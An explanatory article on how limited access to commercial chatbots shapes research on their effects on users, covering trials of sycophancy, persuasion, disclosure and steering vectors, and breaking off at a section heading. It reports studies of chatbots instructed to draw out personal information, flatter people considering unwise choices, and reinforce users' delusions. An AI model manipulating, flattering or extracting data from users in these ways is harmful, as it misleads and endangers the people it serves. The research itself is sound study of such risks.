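# Access to powerful conversational agents and research on their effects on users

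## What the claim of limited access means and which questions it affects

A conversational agent is a computer system that holds a dialogue with a person. The agents discussed here run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Most people know these agents as chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The field of human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computer systems and how those systems affect them. Its researchers ask, for example, whether users trust chatbots' answers too much, or whether months of daily conversation with a chatbot make people more or less lonely.

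A chatbot's developer, the company that trains and offers it, has nearly everything that research on the chatbot's effects on users could use. It has the model and the records of conversations, and it can change what users see from one day to the next. A university psychologist has an ordinary user account, plus whatever the developer or users choose to share or the law makes available. How much this difference limits research has been an open question since at least 2021.

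### The claim of 2021

In December 2021 a group based mostly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). They sorted 21 risks into six areas, one of which covers harms to people who converse with an agent. In their directions for future research, they wrote that human-computer interaction (HCI) research with powerful conversational agents was sparse, "partly due to limited accessibility of such agents to HCI researchers".

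Weidinger and colleagues cited no source for the claim that research was sparse or for the reason they gave. They came closest to an argument in a passage on who should be responsible for reducing risks. There they wrote that training or adapting a large model took rare skill and a great deal of computing, and that only a few research groups and application developers had access to the raw models, so only a few people could look for problems early. They worked inside one of those groups and presumably knew. But a raw model needs more work before it is an agent that a psychologist can put in front of participants, so the passage supports the claim about HCI only loosely.

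The description of research as sparse is easier to check, and it was fair. In *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI*, Pang, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 4,077 papers from CHI, the main HCI conference, for work involving large language models. They found 2 such papers in 2020, 2 in 2021, 9 in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 115 in 2024. These counts include papers that use a model as a research tool or as a stand-in for human participants, so the number of papers on how agents affect users must be smaller still.

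The reason is harder to determine. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known large model of the time, had only come out in 2020, and a study takes a year or more to get from design to print, so there would have been few papers in 2021 even if every researcher had had access. The jump to 115 papers came at the first CHI whose submission deadline fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, as one would expect if availability mattered. But ChatGPT also suddenly made the subject popular, and a count of papers can't separate the effect of access from the effect of popularity.

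### What outsiders could use in 2021

Outsiders had some access. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which let a customer's software send text to the model and get text back without touching the model's internals. By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications ran on it and tens of thousands of developers were building with it. However, there was a waiting list until 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021), some months after Weidinger and colleagues had finished their work in the summer. GPT-3 also only completed text, so anyone who wanted a conversation partner had to make one with a suitable prompt and their own chat window.

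OpenAI also decided what people could make. According to its November 2021 announcement, the company reviewed applications before they went live and prohibited certain kinds of content, including sexual material, deception and anything meant to influence the political process. OpenAI also said it worked with researchers who wanted to study related harms. Still, a study of political nudging or of people's intimate attachment to a chatbot would have come close to the prohibited content, and OpenAI would have decided whether to allow it.

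The case of Jason Rohrer, a game designer, shows how a company can cut off access to a model. Rohrer used GPT-3 to build a warm, curious chatbot named Samantha and let other people make their own versions through a site named Project December. One man made a chatbot that imitated his dead fiancée. NDTV reported that OpenAI told Rohrer to restrict the project or shut it down, and asked him to install an automated monitoring tool, which he refused to do. OpenAI then ended his access. The Next Web (2021) sided with OpenAI that September and dismissed the project as snake oil. That may be right, but the project was also about the closest thing the public had to the companionship agents whose effects Weidinger and colleagues wanted researchers to study, and OpenAI alone could decide whether it kept using GPT-3.

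The complaint about limited access holds for *powerful* agents but would have been wrong about agents in general. Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021) announced on 16 July that anyone could download a chatbot that searched the internet and remembered earlier sessions. Facebook had released its predecessor in the same way in 2020. A university could have used Blender Bot 2.0 in a study lasting several weeks. However, it was a much smaller model than GPT-3, so a researcher in 2021 had to choose between a strong model whose access another organization controlled and a weaker one they could run themselves.

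### The questions about human-like agents

Weidinger and colleagues worry that anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to a system, may lead users to trust and rely on agents too much. A person in distress might take an agent for a competent therapist, for example, or a user might act on a false statement without checking it. People otherwise encounter fluent language only from other people, so users may infer that a fluent agent also has a stable identity, empathy and an ability to reason. They can do this without believing that the agent is human. Weidinger and colleagues cite 2012 work by Kim and Sundar on "mindless" anthropomorphism, in which people responded socially to human-like chatbots even though they knew they were chatbots, and gave more credence to what those chatbots told them.

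Their second worry is that users will disclose private information, which they think could happen for two reasons. People may confide in an agent because it seems human and they trust it as they would a person, or because it is not a person and won't judge them. These explanations are less compatible than they look. Making an agent more human-like should increase disclosure if people confide out of trust, but might at some point reduce it if they confide because they don't expect to be judged. Ischen and colleagues found in 2019 that people told a human-like chatbot more than a machine-like one, which supports the trust explanation, at least for the simple chatbots of the time.

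An agent can also steer a user by choosing which topic to dwell on or how to frame a choice, and the user may not notice. In the catalogue's invented example, a user asks what to cook for dinner and the agent replies with a question about their mood. The evidence for this kind of steering was thin. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which two programs negotiating with each other learned to deceive, with no human user involved. They also draw an analogy with video recommendations, which one group of researchers had linked to excessive use. An agent tuned to the same measures of success might similarly take up people's time and leave them worse off. The catalogue gives this last point a single paragraph, but a good deal of later research studies it under the name psychosocial outcomes, meaning effects on feelings and social life such as loneliness, time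 with other people and emotional dependence.

Weidinger and colleagues marked only stereotypes in this group as "observed"; they marked the risks of overreliance and exploited trust as "anticipated". Voice assistants overwhelmingly presented themselves as female and submissive, and a study of five assistants in South Korea found that all five had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. This is solid evidence of how companies designed their assistants, but much weaker evidence that users came to think differently about women.

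The last worry is that users who see an agent as having intentions of its own may hold it responsible for a harmful answer and overlook the developer who built and sold it.

Nearly all of this evidence came from customer-service bots, health chatbots and voice assistants, most of which did not use language models. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged this and called for research on whether the findings would hold for stronger agents. Extrapolating from them is not simple. Whether trust is undue depends on how often the agent is right, and a modern chatbot is right far more often than a 2012 customer-service bot, so users today could trust their agent more and still make fewer mistakes. Those rarer mistakes may also do more harm, because people have stopped checking.

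Researchers have since taken up some of these questions. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports an experiment in which chatbots that the researchers had instructed to draw out personal details got users to reveal them. The chatbots ran on modern language models, which settles one doubt about the older evidence. Each participant had only one session, so the experiment can't show whether people become warier or more relaxed with practice.

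### What has changed since 2021

Outside researchers can now easily talk to a capable agent, but they lack basic facts about the hundreds of millions of people who use one. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, by its own count, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In September it reported 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a problem with that figure. A 2025 study by OpenAI and academic co-authors explained that the company counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, could be counted twice. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the company still counts this way, or how many separate people the 1.2 billion represents.

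In *Cloze*, Flathers, Cipriani and Torous (2026) write that consumer chatbots give mental-health researchers little experimental control, export data inconsistently, and have safety measures that differ between companies. So "access" has come to mean several things, and it helps to distinguish them.

### Five kinds of access

Every user can **talk to the model**. A researcher can also interview users, survey them, watch them at work, or put the same questions to the chatbot a thousand times and read the answers. These methods study the deployed product, but the researcher controls neither the model nor what the developer adds to it: memory, voice, search, safety filters, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message). *HARP* (2026), which presents a platform for experiments with live models, says that such studies struggle to isolate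 the effect of any one feature because participants get different responses and the researcher can't hold the rest constant.

**Configuring the model** solves much of that. Researchers who use an API or run a model on their own machines can write the system prompt, fix the tone and length of replies, and give different participants different versions. The platform that Flathers and colleagues built also logs each message with the exact model version and instructions behind it, so that others can repeat the study. Researchers who control the chat window can also record what conversation logs miss, and *HARP* captures how people draft, revise and hesitate before they press send. Commercial APIs charge for use, although *Dyadic* (2026), another such platform, can reduce this cost by connecting to openly available models. The larger drawback is a loss of realism, because participants talk to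 something the researchers assembled, without the memory, voice or polish of the product they use at home.

Researchers' designs reflect different views of how much that matters. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) deliberately gives up configuration by adding an animated character to an official commercial voice service. Its reasons are that models small enough to run on one local machine are slower and sound less natural, and that an effect measured with a weaker agent may not carry over to the services people use. The researchers in the 2025 experiment on disclosure made the opposite choice because their ethics rules required models that they could run on their own equipment, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude. They compared responses to sample prompts and found their models about as good as GPT-4, but left it to later work to confirm that the results hold for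 commercial models.

**Altering the weights**, the numbers that make up a trained model, gives researchers more control than writing a system prompt. A few developers publish their models' weights, which lets researchers retrain a model to behave in a particular way, whereas behaviour set by a system prompt may not last through a long conversation. Some experiments depend on this control, such as a trial that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. Open weights also let a university keep participants' conversations on its own premises and continue using a model after its developer would have withdrawn it. HCI researchers have nevertheless made little use of open weights. Pang and colleagues found that the papers in their review overwhelmingly studied closed models, even though authors worried about whether the results could be reproduced.

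**Seeing usage data** means having records of real conversations and of who uses a chatbot, when and how often. Developers hold these records, and outsiders mostly get them from users. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a data company paid volunteers to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories, which the researchers received with names and other identifiers removed. Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, has no API for researchers, so *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) relied largely on what its users wrote on Reddit. The paper warns that Reddit users don't represent everyone on the service.

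Outsiders almost never have the access needed to **vary the deployed product for real users**. A developer can give half of its users a version of the chatbot that flatters them less for a month, then compare the two groups. Outside researchers can do this only if the developer agrees to work with them. On their own, they can at most ask people to change how they use the product.

These five kinds of access can't be ranked from least to most, and what a researcher needs depends on the research question. A laboratory with a model's full weights may never have seen a real user's conversation, while a company's data partner with a million conversations may be unable to change the system prompt.

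| Question | What a study has to do | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do users trust or rely on the agent more than its accuracy justifies? | Vary how human-like or confident the agent sounds, and compare users' reliance with how often it is right | Configuring the model; varying the deployed product to learn whether the effect holds in daily use |
| Do users disclose private information they would otherwise keep to themselves? | Compare disclosure to different versions; look at what people reveal in ordinary use | Configuring the model for the comparison; usage data for ordinary use |
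| Can the agent steer opinions or choices, and does it? | Build versions that steer and versions that don't; search real conversations for steering | Configuring the model, or altering its weights if it resists the instruction; usage data for whether it happens |
| Does heavy use harm well-being or social life? | Follow the same people for weeks or months while their use, or the agent's behaviour, differs by design | Usage data over time; configuring the model for a trial; varying the deployed product for an answer about real users |
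| Does the agent present stereotypes, and do users absorb them? | Record how the agent presents itself; test users' attitudes after different versions | Talking to the model for its presentation; configuring it for the effect on users |
| Do users blame the agent in place of the developer? | Ask whom users hold responsible after an error, with more and less human-like versions | Talking to the model for interviews; configuring it for an experiment |

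### What different studies can establish

Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users. This correlation has several possible explanations. The chatbot may be making people lonely, lonely people may be turning to the chatbot, or something else, such as losing a job, may be causing both. Researchers can adjust their figures for a factor such as job loss only if they asked about it.

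A randomised controlled trial (RCT) avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions at random. If a coin toss decides who gets the human-like version and who gets the plain one, and the groups are large enough, then loneliness, unemployment and any other trait, including those nobody measured, will be spread about evenly between the groups. Any difference between the groups at the end, beyond what chance would produce, then comes from the version they used. Trials also have weaknesses, because participants know they are in a study. In the 2025 disclosure experiment, the researchers conceded that participants' trust in the research team may have carried over to the chatbots.

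Random assignment doesn't prevent selection bias, which occurs when the people or conversations in a study differ systematically from those the conclusion is about. If only enthusiasts volunteer for a trial, its results describe the chatbot's effects on enthusiasts. Studies of usage data are also subject to this bias. For example, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) accepted histories only from people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. This makes sense for studying how use evolves, but it excludes anyone who tried ChatGPT and gave up.

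Effects can also change with longer use. A chatbot may cheer people up in the first week and bore them by the fifth, or a harmless habit may turn into dependence after a year. To detect such changes, researchers have to follow up over time by measuring the same people repeatedly. This is expensive, and people drop out. If those who feel worst leave first, the ones who remain will look well, so dropout is another source of selection bias.

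A trial can also have too few participants to detect rare harms. Suppose a chatbot caused a serious crisis in 1 of every 1,000 users during the weeks of a trial. Among a billion users, that rate would mean a million crises. In a trial with 981 participants, the size of one that MIT and OpenAI researchers ran together, the expected number of cases would be 981 × 0.001, or about one. The chance of no cases at all would be 0.999^981, or about 37%, and the researchers could then report in good faith that nobody came to serious harm.

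Seeing one case wouldn't help much either, because such crises also happen to people who never use a chatbot. If the chatbot doubled the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That figure comes from the usual formula for planning trials, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A trial of 981 people is well suited to studying common effects, such as a small shift in average loneliness, but is very unlikely to detect this increase.

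Usage data have the scale that trials lack. Among ten million users there would be some 20,000 crises, which researchers could find in the records if the conversations revealed them. But the records alone couldn't show that the chatbot had caused half of them, since the people who use it most may already have been heading for trouble. A developer that randomly varies its product for a few hundred thousand users has both the scale to detect rare harms and the experimental control to identify their causes. That makes this kind of access very useful to researchers, and other kinds are only partial substitutes for it when the harms are rare.

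## Simple Chat and Talk2AI: experiments with a chatbot the researchers set up

Psychologists have long run experiments through online surveys. They recruit people from a paid panel such as Prolific and send them to a survey platform such as Qualtrics, which randomly assigns each person to a condition. Replacing the usual text or video with a live chatbot turns the survey into a randomised trial of a conversational agent, and the model's developer only has to supply an ordinary API account. The obstacle is mostly technical, because Qualtrics has no built-in way for participants to chat with a language model. Research teams have had to write their own code, so participants in different studies have seen different chat windows.

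### From survey page to conversation

*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025, revised 2026) describes an open-source tool that replaces most of this code. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, where all three work, hosts a copy that any researcher can use.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a flattering chatbot makes people more certain of their opinions. The team writes an ordinary survey that asks about those opinions before and after a chat. It then creates a project in Simple Chat by entering a project name, a model, a system prompt and the key to its own account with a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The provider bills that account. The team pastes a short HTML snippet into one of the survey's questions. The snippet opens the chat window inside the survey page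 and sends Simple Chat a record of which participant is typing and in which condition.

The survey platform still randomly assigns each participant to a condition. It passes the matching system prompt to the chat window, so both groups see the same window and only the hidden instructions differ. When a participant sends a message, Simple Chat forwards it to the provider, displays the reply and stores both with timestamps. When the study ends, the team downloads the conversations, matches them to the survey answers by participant code and switches the project off so nobody else can use it.

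The system prompt can also differ from person to person. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. The survey inserted their answers into the prompt of a chatbot that argued against that theory, while a control group chatted about something unrelated. Belief in the theories fell substantially and was still lower two months later. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues rebuilt this experiment in Simple Chat as a demonstration but collected no data with it, so it is not yet known whether the result would be the same there.

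Small features of a chat window can affect how people experience a conversation. Simple Chat reveals replies at 20 milliseconds per character, as if someone were typing. In the developers' tests, a complete reply typically took 12 to 16 seconds to appear, mostly because of this animation. Researchers can speed up or remove the animation, so they have to choose a setting and report it.

### Consent, stored messages and safety

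Simple Chat has no consent page, so the survey must obtain consent before the chat opens. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues provide sample wording for telling participants that they will talk to an AI, that its answers may be wrong or inappropriate, who will receive their messages, and how long each recipient may keep them. They also cite Bail's (2024) warning that people who know they are talking to an AI may react more to their idea of AI than to the conversation. This is a bigger problem for studies that use a chatbot as a stand-in for a human than for studies of chatbots' effects, because ordinary users also know they are talking to an AI. Researchers need explicit approval from their ethics committee to conceal from participants that the chatbot is an AI.

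Simple Chat stores every message exactly as the participant typed it. It deletes nothing automatically, and its dashboard has no delete function. A team that promises to erase data by a certain date must therefore remove the records from the database and its backups by hand. Users of the hosted service would presumably have to ask the institute to do this. The model's provider may also hold a copy, so the team should seek an agreement that the provider won't keep any data or train on it. For sensitive topics, Bermudez Schettino and colleagues recommend running a model with open weights on the university's own computers.

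That recommendation makes safety harder because Simple Chat relies on the provider's content filter and has none of its own. A university that hosts the model becomes the provider, and unless it adds a filter, only the model's safety training protects participants. Privacy matters most in studies of people in distress, and a bad reply could also do the most harm in those studies. Researchers can try to provoke harmful answers before the study starts, read conversations while it runs, and give participants contacts for support. They may also need clinicians to monitor chats with vulnerable participants.

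### Four weeks of argument in Italy

Most experiments of this kind involve a single conversation. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) presents data from a longer experiment, which the researchers ran on their own web platform. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults argued with a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Each conversation had ten turns of one message and one reply, for a total of 3,080 conversations and 30,800 turns.

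The platform randomly assigned each participant one of four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-chat V3 or Mistral Large) and one of three topics (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation). Participants kept the same model and topic throughout. Their first message had to contain at least 50 words, and on-screen cards encouraged them to demand details, offer counterarguments or question the chatbot's certainty. The platform also added hidden instructions to their messages. On the first turn, these told the model to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments. On later turns, they told it to reply in about 100 words and to "never allow the user to change the subject".

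Before each session, participants answered questions about their trust in language models, their enjoyment of difficult thinking and their personality. Afterwards they rated on a 100-point scale how convinced they still were of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how human the chatbot had seemed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and an organisation working on the topic. Finally, they wrote at least 50 words about what they now thought.

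It is not yet known whether the conversations changed people's minds, because Carrillo and colleagues published the data for others to analyse and did not report results on persuasion. They did report that the questionnaire scales for trust and for enjoyment of thinking worked similarly enough in all four weeks for researchers to compare scores over time, although the statistical support was weaker for trust. The sample of 770 participants, which was meant to represent a country, also included 69 people who had never heard of language models like ChatGPT and whom a sample of chatbot users would have missed.

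The study's design limits what analysts can conclude from the data. Participants didn't state their position on the topic before the first chat, so the main evidence of a change of mind is their own account of it. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so changes in their answers over the four weeks could come from the conversations, the news or boredom with the survey. The random assignment does allow a comparison between the four models, as long as similar people dropped out of each group.

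Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four sessions and 770 (29%) also passed the quality checks. Participants had to write 50 words about health misinformation, argue for ten turns and come back a week later to do it again, so the 770 are probably more patient than most Italians.

Even some participants who stayed in the study may have put little effort into their answers. In the example Carrillo and colleagues print, one participant was 100% convinced of their initial arguments but rated the change in their opinion at 50 out of 100. Their written view of climate change is an encyclopaedic summary with a bulleted list of causes, and it looks very much like chatbot output. The quality checks removed unfinished conversations and people who gave the same answer to every questionnaire item, so they wouldn't have caught pasted text.

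### Three weeks of flattery

A larger trial gives clearer answers because it had comparison groups. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to affirm whatever the user thinks. They ran five studies with 3,075 participants, and the main one followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group that only filled in surveys at the start and end. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement could do harm there.

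All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o. Ibrahim and colleagues made one sycophantic with a system prompt alone. The neutral one took more work because models already tend to agree with users, so they had the model write a reply and then used a second call to remove any affirming language. For the challenging one, they inserted a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out flaws in their reasoning. No company offers a version of GPT-4o with the affirming language removed, so outsiders can make this comparison only by configuring the model themselves.

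After three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral chatbot. They were also a little less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

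These effects are small. Of the four primary outcomes Ibrahim and colleagues named in advance, the sycophantic and neutral groups differed significantly only in their preference for AI advice. They did not differ significantly in how well they felt other humans understood them, in intellectual humility or in whether they rated themselves above average. The researchers had registered satisfaction with social life only as an exploratory measure. Still, a shift of this size is worth taking seriously because it followed a dozen conversations between ordinary people and a chatbot on ordinary topics, and because about 84% of participants with a chatbot completed every session.

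### What participants don't get

A model in a chatbot that researchers set up can behave differently from the same model in its maker's app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the companies' websites and through their APIs. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs. Using the products' leaked system prompts or changing the settings available to API customers did not reliably close the gap. The researchers had switched off memory, and web search where they could, so their figure leaves out the effects of features that many people use every day.

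Psychologists may care less about a few percentage points on a knowledge test than about how a chatbot treats someone who is losing touch with reality. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user drifting into conspiracy theories or mania in 56 conversations, each 20 turns long, with two ChatGPT models. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, on a measure covering flattery, escalation, harmful advice and the reinforcement of delusions. It also pointed the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5, by contrast, did slightly worse on the website. The exact ratios are uncertain because each version had only 14 conversations and the human graders agreed only moderately. But because the direction of the difference changed between the two, researchers can't simply apply the same correction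 to every model.

This weakens some conclusions more than others. The trial of flattery compared two versions of one model in the same window, so it can show the effect of extra agreement on people even if neither version matches ChatGPT. But because nobody in the trial used ChatGPT, the results can't show how much ChatGPT's level of agreement affects its users. Ibrahim and colleagues also reset the chatbot's memory after every conversation. They expect that a chatbot that remembers a user's past troubles could make people feel understood with even less effort. If so, their trial may understate the effect.

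Participants also differ from real users in that they open a chatbot because the study tells them to, rather than because they want something from it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute chat. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had wanted an AI to begin with. An experiment that sends everyone to the chatbot mixes people who wanted one with people who would never have opened one, and its average may describe neither group. Asking about preferences before the assignment, as Shi and colleagues did, takes only one extra question and lets researchers analyse the two groups separately.

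Persuasion experiments have a similar weakness. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest so far, described in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British participants and 19 models arguing for positions on 707 political issues. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a written message from the same model, and at least a third of the effect remained a month later. Participants could leave after two turns but stayed for seven on average, so they seem to have been interested. But they had signed up for a paid survey, and the researchers doubt whether people would sit through long, fact-heavy political arguments with a chatbot in their own time.

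The experiments' length is the hardest limitation to overcome. Even three or four weeks, a long time for an experiment, is short compared with a habit, and Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects of flattery would grow or level off over months. A year-long version would be expensive, mainly because participants have to be paid. The researchers paid a median of $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for people who finished all 12 sessions. At that hourly rate, 10,000 ten-minute conversations, roughly the number in a trial of this size, would cost $20,000 before bonuses and the panel's fees.

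The bill for the model depends on its price and how much people type. It can also grow by accident, because anyone with the link to a Simple Chat window can use the model at the researchers' expense. Simple Chat lets researchers cap the number of conversations, turns and tokens (the small pieces of text by which providers charge), but these limits are off by default.

### Models that change or disappear

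In a long study, the model may also change before the study ends. Providers give many models dated version names, such as the GPT-4o of 20 November 2024 that Ibrahim and colleagues used. They also offer names ending in "latest", and *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) warns that providers update the models behind those names without notice. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API name twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had reversed completely. In a three-month trial, such a change would give people who joined late a different treatment from those who joined early, and the researchers might never notice.

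Dated versions of the same model can also differ considerably. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, and the newer one moved people's opinions 3.5 percentage points further. They estimated that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power would add about 3.2 points. A paper that reports only that its chatbot "used GPT-4o" therefore omits the version, which may matter more than the model's size.

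Many papers leave out the exact model version. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language processing and found that only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Of the 20,575 papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its provider had since marked for retirement, and 34.3% on at least one that had already been shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from those companies had been shut down. These are mostly technical papers. The figures may be better or worse for experiments with human participants, but those experiments depend on the same models and retirement dates.

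An experiment on people can never be repeated exactly, because a replication needs new participants. If the original model is no longer available, a failed replication is much harder to interpret. In persuasion research, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies and found that telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, increasing persuasion by 27% over a basic prompt. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same prompt in two experiments with 19,145 participants and found no overall advantage. The prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from about 20 percentage points to 11.

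Chen and colleagues suspect that the newer models caused the difference in results. However, they had also changed the issues from British to American politics. Running old and new models side by side on the same people would test the models' effect separately, but this is possible only while the old models remain available.

Researchers can protect their findings against a model being changed or withdrawn by using open weights, which keep the exact version available, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out. They can also compare models within the experiment. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants were randomly assigned to a more or less sycophantic chatbot, running on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. If sycophancy has the same effect with both models, the finding is more likely to remain valid after they are replaced. This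 design requires a larger sample, since each combination needs enough participants.

### What the terms of use allow

A provider can also stop a study by enforcing its rules, as OpenAI did with Jason Rohrer's chatbots in 2021. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. Several clauses come close to the ordinary work of a psychologist:

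| What the terms restrict | Whose terms | Research it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Anthropic; OpenAI for workplaces and education | Detecting loneliness or distress in participants' messages |
| Classifying people by social behaviour or personal traits | OpenAI | Estimating personality from conversations |
| Impersonating humans or passing a chatbot off as one | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek | Comparing reactions to a human and to an AI without revealing which is which |
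| Products or services that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair decisions | Anthropic | Experiments on deception and persuasion |

It is unclear how broadly these clauses apply. Anthropic's clause on manipulation concerns someone who develops a product or supports a service, and a chat window used in a survey for three weeks may or may not count as either. OpenAI prohibits national security uses without its "review and approval", but Davidson and colleagues found no link to a process for requesting approval. Companies can also change their terms during a funded project.

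Researchers still run many studies close to the limits set by the terms. Chen and colleagues told models from four companies to change people's minds about immigration and the minimum wage, and the models almost always complied. In one conversation, Claude declined to persuade and presented both sides. Ibrahim and colleagues had an OpenAI model flatter people who were considering bad decisions. However, published studies are a poor guide to how many projects cautious university lawyers have turned down.

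Davidson and colleagues read documents and did not interview researchers, so they can't supply that number either. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research with ethical oversight. It seems easy for a company to grant, and it would save researchers from guessing what each clause means.

### Models that outsiders can't use

Some capable models are unavailable to researchers, however carefully they read the terms. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) recounts that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations for securing their software. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold internal models far more powerful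 than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released.

This matters less for research on users than it might seem. A model can't affect the public through conversation if the public can't talk to it, and a psychologist studying how chatbots affect friendships needs the ones people use. It also isn't clear that a more capable model has a stronger effect on its users. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which they thought was considerably larger. They attributed such differences to how developers adjust a model after its initial training. Some evidence does link capability to persuasion. Chen and colleagues found that models from 2025 were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, whereas an earlier study had found no significant difference between AI and human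 persuasion, and they attribute the change to the general rise in capability.

If they are right, restricted access gives outsiders less time to prepare. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, in June 2026, about two months after the restricted preview. A trial like the one on flattery takes three weeks to run and months to plan and analyse, so outsiders who start on release day will publish after millions of people have used the model for much of a year. Access a few months before release would let them test for a jump in persuasiveness or emotional pull while the developer could still address it.

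## The relationship-seeking AI trial: an experiment that needed open weights

Participants can often undo a system prompt by asking the chatbot to behave differently. It is also hard to write a prompt that makes one chatbot exactly half as warm as another. Both problems make it harder to study how much warmth it takes for people to become attached to a chatbot, and whether the attachment lasts beyond the first few days.

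Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, got around both by changing an open-weight model's internal activations while it ran. Most of them work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They call a chatbot relationship-seeking ("warm" here) if it jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have lived through things, confides in the user and shows an interest in them. A relationship-avoiding ("cold") chatbot is formal and businesslike.

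### How a steering vector works

A language model passes text through a series of layers. At each layer it represents every small piece of the text as a long list of numbers, the activations, and the next layer takes these as its input. Llama-3.1-70B, the Meta model that Kirk and colleagues used, has 80 layers, and each list contains 8,192 numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations at one layer shifts everything the model computes afterwards, for example towards warmer replies. If h stands for the original activations, v for the vector and λ (lambda) for its strength, then the new activations are

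h′ = h + λv

At λ = 0, the model behaves as Meta released it. The researchers add the full vector at λ = +1, which produces the warmest chatbot in the trial, and subtract it at λ = −1, which produces the coldest. At λ = +0.5 and λ = −0.5, they add or subtract half the vector.

The vector doesn't change the model's weights, but researchers still need the weights so they can run the model themselves and add the vector at the 31st of its 80 layers. An ordinary commercial API doesn't allow this.

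To find the vector v, Kirk and colleagues had three language models write thousands of example conversations in which the same message gets one warm and one cold reply. A training procedure then adjusted v until adding it made the warm replies more likely and the cold ones less likely, while subtracting it did the opposite. For each reply, the procedure calculated R, the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability with v to its probability without it. When v was added, training pushed up R(warm) − R(cold). If v doubled the probability of the warm reply and halved that of the cold one, this difference would be log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. Pairs that v already separated well counted for less in training.

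The researchers tried this at several layers of two sizes of Llama. They chose layer 31 of the larger model because it offered the best balance between changing the chatbot's warmth and keeping its replies coherent.

### Was it better than a prompt?

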